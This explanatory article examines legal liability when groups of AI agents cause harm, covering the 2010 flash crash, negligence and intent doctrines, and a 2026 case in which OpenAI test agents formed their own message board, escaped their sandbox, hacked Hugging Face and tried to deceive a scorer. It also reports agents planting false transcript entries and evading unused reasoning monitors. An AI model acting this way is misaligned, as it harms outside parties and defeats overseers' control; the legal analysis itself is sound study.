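# Legal Responsibility for Harm Caused by Groups of AI Agents

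## How several AI agents can cause a harm that nobody intended

Legal responsibility for harm caused by groups of AI agents concerns who must pay, or face punishment, when several AI programs together do damage that no person planned. An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person or another program, works out the steps and carries them out with little supervision. It may search websites, write and run code, send messages or spend money. Most agents now run on a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and responds to instructions in ordinary language.

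An AI agent chooses many of its own steps instead of following only those a programmer wrote, and its choices are hard to predict. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, a study based on US law, trace much of the legal difficulty to this. An agent may behave differently when its user merely rewords an instruction, and distracting or hostile text it encounters can divert it from its task. No user can write an instruction that covers every situation, so some of the agent's actions will not be based on anything the user asked for.

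### How agents come to act together

A developer (a company that builds a model or an agent) can join several agents by giving each a role and having an orchestrating agent divide a task among them. Agents also meet without anyone planning it, because they use the same websites, marketplaces and messaging systems. Either way, one agent's output becomes another's input, and a small oddity can grow as it passes between them. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) adds that agents can learn from and adapt to one another, and that patterns of behaviour can arise which no programmer wrote and which people may struggle to detect or explain. An emergent group of agents is a set of AI agents whose joint conduct arises from their interaction, without any person having designed or ordered it.

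Groups of AI agents form in three settings. In the first, a single company runs every agent. For example, a travel firm might have one agent search for flights, another reserve hotels, a third take payment and a fourth check their work. The firm chose these agents, can read their records and can switch them off.

In another setting, a task passes along a chain of agents that belong to different companies. For example, a traveller's agent asks an airline's agent for a seat, and the airline's agent asks a payment company's agent to charge the card. Contracts usually connect neighbours in the chain, but no company sees the whole chain. Gabison and Xian point out that many firms that sell agents get the underlying model from someone else, so the chain is also longer than it looks.

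The remaining setting is a shared market or network in which independent agents interact. For example, thousands of travellers' agents compete for the same hotel rooms while the hotels' agents adjust prices in response. The agents' owners have no contract with one another and may not know the others exist. This setting has the longest record of harm, because trading programs were interacting on stock exchanges well before language models existed.

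### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures contracts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated it together. Their staffs reported on 30 September 2010, and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reproduces the executive summary.

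Investors were already nervous about European government debt. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

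High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very fast and seldom hold much for long, were the likely buyers of the first batch. They soon had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 their programs sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce this holding, and in the same minutes traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The mutual fund's program set its pace by trading volume, so the extra trading made it sell faster, although buyers who meant to keep the contracts had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, passing the same positions back and forth, and ended with only about 200 more than they had started with. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds,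 and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to climb.

Prices of some individual shares moved even more sharply. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices suddenly fell, and a significant number of firms then left the market altogether. Some orders could be matched only with placeholder quotes, so shares traded for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40 p.m. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all of those trades. Trades below the 60% threshold stood, including those of investors who had sold at half the earlier price.

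No program had to malfunction for this to happen. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined transaction records for every E-mini account on 6 May and the three days before. They found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, though that of the slower market makers did. The mutual fund's program sold exactly as its owner had set it to sell. The episode is a more troubling precedent because these were fixed programs with far less freedom than a present-day AI agent, and their interaction alone was enough to cause the harm.

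Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit" for the crash. The joint report did not name the mutual fund company, but Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, identifies it as Waddell & Reed. There seems to be no public record of a charge against the company over the sale, or against the high-frequency traders over their part in the crash.

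Prosecutors did charge one man, Navinder Sarao, a small trader who worked from his parents' house in suburban London. He used an automated program for spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply and demand. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. His scheme ran from at least January 2009 to April 2014, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In the regulator's parallel civil case, a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million and permanently banned him from trading, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He spent four months in a London jail after his arrest and was later sentenced to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets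 no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes that sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation" with the government.

This is not a finding that Sarao caused the crash. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders that day, and his false orders made up between 20% and 29% of the sell side of the order book. But the program's orders were gone by 1:40 p.m. Chicago time (2:40 in New York), about a minute before the steepest fall began. He had also used such methods for years without a similar result. The CFTC described the loss of buyers as a cause only together with "other market events", and Yadav thinks commentators are right to question whether such a minor trader could have caused the crash alone. Sarao was liable for deceiving other traders, and no court appears to have held anyone legally responsible for the crash as a whole.

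The regulators' main response was to change the rules of trading. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. In 2012 it replaced this with price bands outside which no trade may take place. It also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, as the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains. The earlier thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, measured on the Dow Jones index, had not been triggered on 6 May. Rules like these work without anybody having to prove fault. However, they depend on exchanges that handle the trades and can stop them, and agents dealing with one another across the open internet have no equivalent.

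### Civil and criminal liability

Where no such safeguard exists, a victim must rely on the general law. In a civil case, the victim sues for compensation and must normally show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes to punish and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Much harmful conduct is neither a civil wrong nor a crime. Campedelli gives the example of two agents that distort prices in an online marketplace without breaking any explicit rule. He calls this behaviour "deviant", and keeps "unlawful" for breaches of rules such as privacy regulations or contracts, and "criminal" for acts such as fraud or breaking into a computer system.

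Negligence is the civil claim with the widest reach. The claimant must prove four things:

- duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care;
- breach: the defendant fell short of the care that a reasonable person would have taken;
- causation: the breach brought about the harm, which usually means that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that harm of this kind was foreseeable;
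- damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the courts recognise.

In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reported that a man in Australia who wanted a place in a full fitness class left the matter to his agent, which allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer. A claim by that customer would depend mostly on breach, meaning whether the user should have set limits or the developer should have tested for this behaviour and blocked it. If instead one company's agent had found the weakness in the system and posted it on a shared forum, and another company's agent had read the post and used it, each company could argue that its own agent did nothing harmful alone, or that it could not have foreseen what the other would do. Duty is a further obstacle when the loss is purely financial, as it was for investors in the flash crash, because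 US and English courts are reluctant to make people liable in negligence for such losses to strangers.

Most serious crimes also require mens rea, a guilty state of mind. The usual grades are intent (wanting the result), knowledge (being practically certain of it) and recklessness (seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway). Some offences require only gross carelessness, and a few minor ones require no fault at all. Spoofing requires intent, because the offence consists of placing an order while intending to cancel it. Sarao's program placed and altered the orders automatically, but prosecutors could prove that Sarao himself had the required intent. The crash could have happened without anyone at the mutual fund company wanting it or even thinking of it.

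An AI system is not a legal person, so prosecutors and claimants look for a human being or a company behind it. A legal person can hold rights, owe duties, own property, and sue or be sued in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and statutes give companies the same status. An AI agent has no money to pay damages, and a court cannot imprison it. The usual candidates are its developer, its deployer (the person or company that puts the agent to work for its own purposes) and its user, who gives it the particular task. One person may be both deployer and user, as the man who wanted the fitness class perhaps was. Axios adds the cloud provider that hosts the model. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

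Lawyers can connect these defendants to an agent's actions in several ways. Gabison and Xian start from employment law. A deployer that picks an unsuitable agent without checking it might be liable for negligent selection, and one that fails to watch over it might be liable for negligent supervision. They think negligent supervision fits better once an agent begins choosing other agents for parts of the work. An employer can also be vicariously liable, meaning that it pays for a wrong its employee committed on the job, even if the employer was careful. This analogy is strained because vicarious liability ordinarily starts from a wrong by the employee, and a program without legal personality cannot commit one.

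Claimants may also be able to use product liability law. In the US, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings, often under strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. Courts have not settled whether an AI agent is a product or a service. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, he said. Anat Lior of Drexel University was more hopeful about proof. She said that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software. This seems right for one car, but the flash crash involved no such obvious violation, since each firm's program could look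 unremarkable by itself.

Yadav argues that negligence law has a problem in automated markets beyond the difficulty of proof. Programmers must write trading instructions in advance, based on their best guess about how other programs will behave, so even careful firms will make some errors, and negligence law holds only careless firms liable. Strict liability would cover those errors too, but a trading firm can easily cause losses far larger than it could ever pay.

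### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel, named the underlying problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can properly be held responsible. Matthias starts from the premise that we may justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between courses of action. An operator who uses an ordinary machine as the manual describes is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. Matthias argues that this division fails for machines that keep learning in use. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The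 manufacturer could not have predicted what the system would do after months of adapting, and the building's owner did nothing wrong by running it.

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument, which makes the gap look wider than it is in law. Legislatures can impose strict liability on people who had no control over the particular event. He also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warning of its dangers, which is close to an ordinary negligence claim. He locates the problem in machines that learn, but the flash crash suggests that this is too narrow. A firm could understand every line of its own program and still have no way to know how other firms' programs would respond to it. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2 December 2026) still finds essential gaps in liability for the acts of agents,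 especially where model developers are concerned.

Whether a gap exists in a given case depends on three questions. The first is whose state of mind counts. Most crimes, and civil claims such as fraud, require that somebody intended or knew something. When no individual did, a court has to decide whether a company can have the required intent or knowledge, or conceivably the collection of agents itself, if it is organised enough to be what philosophers call a group agent. The second question is whose act caused the harm, when each program's contribution was harmless alone or when several were each necessary. The third is who pays if nobody was at fault. Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, so it doesn't help when there is no wrongdoer. Matthias's answer for blameless accidents was that society as a whole bears the cost, through taxes and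 insurance. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, part of the cost stayed with investors whose trades fell short of the 60% threshold for cancellation.

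## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 and the lawsuits against OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, but it had not told them to attack another company and had tried to keep them off the internet. OpenAI built and ran every agent, whereas the programs in the flash crash belonged to many firms, so this case has an obvious defendant. The dispute is over what OpenAI must have known or done to be liable.

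Most of the public facts come from two investigations published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI set out its own findings in a technical report and gave a shorter account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported the other investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their text. The agents' records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used other agents to read much of them. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the intrusion. They made mistakes, some of which the investigators caught late, and METR could not rule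 out that these agents had been deceptive, so its counts are best read as estimates.

### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 exercises in attacking software. An agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block hacking in its public products, to measure the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

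Some of the exercises seem to have had no solution. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another came from this group. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible exercise left a request for help on a software server that all the agents used, and other agents found the request. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the server as a message board. According to METR, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

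The agents soon divided the work. Some looked for weaknesses, some searched for passwords and some mainly coordinated. The most active coordinator called itself PHASEONE, followed by a number that OpenAI has withheld. It was an orchestrating agent, though no person had given it that role. It arrived about ten hours after the board began and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE.

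The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own exercises but teach the others something. The agents developed shared commands such as HOLD, STOP and VETO, but these did not always work. One agent complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause.

The agents' common aim was a passing score. They had worked out the flags within hours, but some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore put most of their effort into finding ways to deceive the scorer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made answers. In both accounts, damaging Hugging Face was not the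 goal. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the flags were obtained, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

The agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the message board, and more than 90% of them joined in.

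Many did so after reasoning in writing that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that noted it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorisation to carry on. Other agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and left, and some took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

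This was an emergent group of agents, though OpenAI's training seems to have made such a group more likely. The company had taught its models to work together through an official tool. It later found that agents had in rare cases improvised their own channels during training, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one training run that contributed to the research model. A claimant who has to prove that the group was foreseeable would probably start with these findings.

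### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

What OpenAI's staff knew was not among the seven questions METR had agreed to answer, so the chronology below rests on OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs left messages for one another, and some reached the internet | Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access |
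| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the shared software server | A security alert on 27 June led responders to the run and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the server | After an alert on 5 July, responders found the takeover, shut the server down and closed the routes they had found; testing resumed on 7 July |
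| 8–13 July | Agents built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced an intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July started an inquiry; on 20 July staff linked their agents to Hugging Face and told the company; OpenAI went public on 21 July |

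The warnings reached different people. A team had seen a message board in May, and responders had seen one on 27 June. But OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident were not aware of the message board or of the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the takeover as a security fault in one server, repaired it and let the tests resume.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner. It also had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not using it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These admissions are damaging in any case about carelessness, but less so in a case about knowledge, because OpenAI says nobody there knew before 20 July that its agents had entered Hugging Face's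 systems.

### The three lawsuits

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI, but a nonprofit, a coalition of advocacy groups and the State of California each have. All three sued in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A plaintiff can show that a practice is unlawful by proving that it violated another statute. Private plaintiffs can win an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, but not damages. The latest publicly reported step in all three cases seems to be the filing of the complaint.

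Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the first suit on 29 September. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported it the next morning, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the fullest account. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's computer crime statute, and that this made its practices unlawful. It seeks its legal fees and an injunction forbidding OpenAI to enter other people's computers knowingly and without authorisation, directly or through agents. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the hack "a serious incident" but the suit "completely without merit".

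LASST also argues that OpenAI's practices were unfair, whether or not they broke section 502. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses the company of leaving others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. This argument may hold up better than the section 502 claim because it does not depend on what OpenAI knew about Hugging Face.

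On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their lawyers include LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, and its partner law firm, Gerstein Harrow. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the July intrusion and then lists other incidents, including an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government health database and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that none of the five companies can reliably control its systems, and they too want an injunction.

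California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone on 16 November, apparently the first suit by a US state over the intrusion. He alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its testing, and created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on whether the court counts one violation per misleading statement, per incident or per person misled.

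The state relies on a pattern of incidents as well as the July attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026), and the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

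Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its contact with the attorney general's office, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. His point that every laboratory had identified the problem is awkward for OpenAI, because the claim depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. His objection about being singled out doesn't apply to the 12 November case, which also names four competitors as defendants.

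### Access "knowingly and without permission"

Section 502 makes it an offence, among other things, to access a computer system "knowingly and without permission", or to cause such access. It also lets the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue for a resulting loss. Hugging Face could therefore claim damages directly, but LASST cannot, so it relies on the Unfair Competition Law. Whitmer said that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing.

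Permission should be an easy issue. Hugging Face had not agreed to the attack, and some of its users leaving credentials exposed online did not authorise strangers to use them. It is also easy to argue that OpenAI caused the access, since it built the models, removed the filters, set the impossible exercises and started the runs. But section 502 requires a knowing act. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is an offence only if done knowingly, and that OpenAI might not have meant to attack Hugging Face.

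LASST alleges knowledge in two ways. The first is that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face. The evidence for this is direct, since one agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". If a human employee had written that, a prosecutor would have little left to prove about the employee's state of mind. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and section 502 does not treat a program's recorded reasoning as the knowledge of the company running it, so a court would have to decide to do so.

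LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The chronology helps OpenAI on actual knowledge. Before 8 July, its staff knew that agents had reached the internet and taken over a server, but the server was OpenAI's own, and reaching the internet is not the same as entering someone else's private system. In California criminal law, a defendant acts "knowingly" if they know the relevant facts, even if they don't know that the conduct is illegal. A court might also accept that OpenAI need not have had Hugging Face in mind, so long as it knew that its agents were entering outsiders' systems. Even then, LASST would have to show that someone at OpenAI knew this in time, unless the law allows a court to combine what separate employees knew.

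OpenAI says in its technical report that on 13 and 26 May, agents in training runs used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online. It has found no link between the 26 May activity and the July attack, and it does not say when its staff first learned of either episode. LASST's case would be much stronger if internal messages showed that someone at OpenAI noticed the activity in May and the tests continued.

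Willful blindness is a substitute for actual knowledge. US courts usually require that the defendant believed a fact to be highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. In LASST's favour, OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had seized a server, without the software that would have read the agents' reasoning. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the accusation as a failure to rein in agents that OpenAI already knew were running amok. But OpenAI also investigated the takeover, closed the routes it had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. A company that repairs a fault and wrongly believes the matter closed has been careless, perhaps reckless, but not obviously willfully blind. LASST does, however, benefit from the lower civil standard of proof.

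California's nuisance claim requires a different kind of knowledge. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The companies had to know the paint was dangerous, but not which houses or children it would harm. OpenAI's awareness that its agents had repeatedly escaped control fits that test far better than it fits section 502. The state may have more trouble showing interference with a right of the general public, since the main victim was one company. Courts have also sometimes resisted extending nuisance law to new industries, as Oklahoma's Supreme Court did in 2021 when it overturned a judgment over opioid marketing.

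A negligence claim would not require proof that OpenAI knew about the intrusion. Hugging Face could argue that a reasonable company would have found out what the agents had been doing on the message board before restarting the tests on 7 July. OpenAI's concession about early signals would support that argument, as would the estimate that monitoring could have caught the agents a day ahead. On the published facts, this looks like the most straightforward claim against OpenAI, but nobody seems to have brought it.

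### The law against blaming the AI

LASST expected OpenAI to answer that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. It therefore relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which legislators passed in 2025 as bill AB 316 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

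OpenAI developed and used these agents, so section 1714.46 applies to it in both roles. The section prevents OpenAI from arguing that an agent's independent decision broke the link between the company's conduct and the harm. That argument might otherwise have had some appeal, because courts sometimes treat another person's free and deliberate act as breaking this link. OpenAI could have quoted the agents' own doubts and debates as proof that the decision was independent.

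However, the section removes a defence without adding anything to the plaintiff's case. A defence is a reason why a defendant should escape liability even if the plaintiff proves every element of the claim. If the claim requires knowledge, OpenAI can still argue that it did not know, because that argument denies an element of the claim. LASST might reply that this reintroduces the autonomy argument indirectly, since OpenAI did not know because the agents acted on their own. That reply probably goes too far, because the section is about what caused the harm, and a company can be ignorant of what its software is doing for many reasons besides the software's autonomy.

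Causation also remains open, because the section preserves a defendant's right to bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI could not argue that its agents acted on their own, but it could still argue that the intrusion was unforeseeable after the repairs of early July, or that others shared the blame, including the maker of the faulty server software and the users who had left their credentials exposed.

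Section 1714.46 gives nobody a right to sue, either. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the intrusion. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss, provided the organisation spent it defending an existing mission and not preparing the lawsuit. LASST therefore has a respectable argument, though OpenAI will probably question whether briefings on AI incidents are a loss for a group whose work is AI safety law. Another difficulty is that section 1714.46 applies to harm to the plaintiff, and the agents did nothing to LASST, which chose to spend those hours responding.

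The State of California can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing a loss of its own. It also needs section 1714.46 less, because it mainly challenges decisions that people at OpenAI made about testing, monitoring and what to tell the public. The section would be of little use in a criminal trial, because it belongs to the Civil Code and refers to a plaintiff, and a prosecutor would still have to prove every element of section 502.

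### If five companies had run the agents

Several things that are usually hard to establish are easy to establish in this case. OpenAI developed the models, deployed the agents and wrote the test conditions, so a court does not have to trace responsibility through a chain of contracts. OpenAI also holds the agents' records and can probably pay any likely judgment. Because all 700 agents were OpenAI's, a court does not need to decide which of them did the damage.

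If five companies had instead each run 240 of the 1,200 agents, and the message board had been a public website, it would have been much harder to find out what happened. METR needed about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the attack by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, but each of the five companies would have held only its own agents' transcripts. Some of the records might also have been unreliable, since METR found false entries that agents had planted in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

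Causation would become a real dispute. In July one agent found working credentials, another reproduced the first successful technique and shared it, a third gained control of a server, and hundreds then followed. More than 90% of the established agents took part, so most of the five companies could say that the attack would have gone ahead without their agents. One agent also paused over the harm to real infrastructure until another posted "GO". If the two had belonged to different companies, the first agent's company would say that its agent had stopped until the other intervened, and the second agent's company would say that its agent had only posted a message.

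Fault would also be harder to prove. The warnings of May, 27 June and 5 July all reached people within one organisation, which is why the failure to connect them looks so bad. If the warnings had been spread across five companies, each might have seen only one odd episode in a test and had no reason to suspect a pattern.

Section 1714.46 would stop each company from blaming its own AI, but each could present evidence that the other four were at fault. It is unclear whether a company could also argue that a competitor's agent had acted autonomously, since the section covers AI that the defendant itself developed, modified or used. The suit of 12 November names five companies as defendants, but it is unlikely to settle this question because each of the incidents it opens with involves only one company's agents.

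Stopping the agents would also have been harder with five companies involved. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model behind the attack, but each of the five companies could have withdrawn only its own agents. Any remaining agents could still have read the others' findings on the message board.

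## How courts find intent in a company when no employee had it

A company has no mind, so when a law requires intent or knowledge, a court needs a rule for deciding whose thoughts count as the company's. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating one party's act or state of mind as another's. Between them, OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the company says nobody there knew that its agents were inside another firm's servers. Whether OpenAI "knew" may therefore depend on whether a company can know something that no individual in it knew. US, English and Australian courts approach that question differently.

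### Borrowing one person's state of mind

US law starts from respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), the rule that a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved the rule for crimes in 1909, in a case about illegal rebates that a railway's staff had given to a sugar shipper. The company can be guilty even if the employee is junior or the company had forbidden the conduct.

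Under this rule, courts can convict a company that looks more like a victim. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) gives the example of Sun-Diamond, a growers' company whose lobbyist defrauded it to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. An appeals court upheld the charges against the company because the lobbyist might also have meant, in some muddled way, to help his employer. A badly run company can also escape conviction under the rule if no single employee committed a crime.

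English law traditionally used a narrower rule, the identification doctrine. Only the people who are a company's "directing mind and will", in practice its directors and a few very senior managers, count as the company. The leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass*, began when a Tesco shop ran out of washing powder it had advertised at a discount and put out full-price packs instead. The shop's manager failed to notice. In 1971 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the manager was too junior to count as Tesco. The company could therefore blame him as "another person" and avoid conviction.

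The doctrine made large companies harder to convict than small ones, because their senior people are further from the work. In 1987 a ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it. But the manslaughter prosecution failed because prosecutors could not show gross negligence by any one person senior enough to count as the company. In 2007 Parliament changed the law so that a company can be guilty of manslaughter because of how its senior management organised its activities.

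Parliament has since widened the rule for other crimes. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running the whole company or a substantial part of it, which includes many managers below the board. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, extends this rule to all offences. Since September 2025 a large organisation has also been liable if an employee or other associated person commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Even these wider rules require a person to have committed the crime, so they don't apply when only programs carried out the act.

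### Adding up what employees know

The collective knowledge doctrine goes beyond respondeat superior by treating a company as knowing the sum of what its employees separately know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston.

US banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer of one bank, handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. The failure to report was a crime only if it was willful.

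The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that the bank knew it had to report. The jury could find that one employee knew, or treat the bank's knowledge as "the totality of what all of the employees know". Under the second approach, if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury was combining the employees' knowledge of a legal duty, not of the withdrawals, since the teller who handed over the cash saw the full amount.

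To conclude that the failure was willful, the jury had to find knowledge and also find either that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. The judge told the jurors to consider what the bank had done to teach its staff the law, check their compliance, respond to warnings and carry out its own policies.

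The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers. The court fined the bank $1.24 million, though the statute allowed up to $500,000 for each count. On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction let the jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among employees as they divide work, and that a company should not be able to plead innocence because nobody combined what its employees knew.

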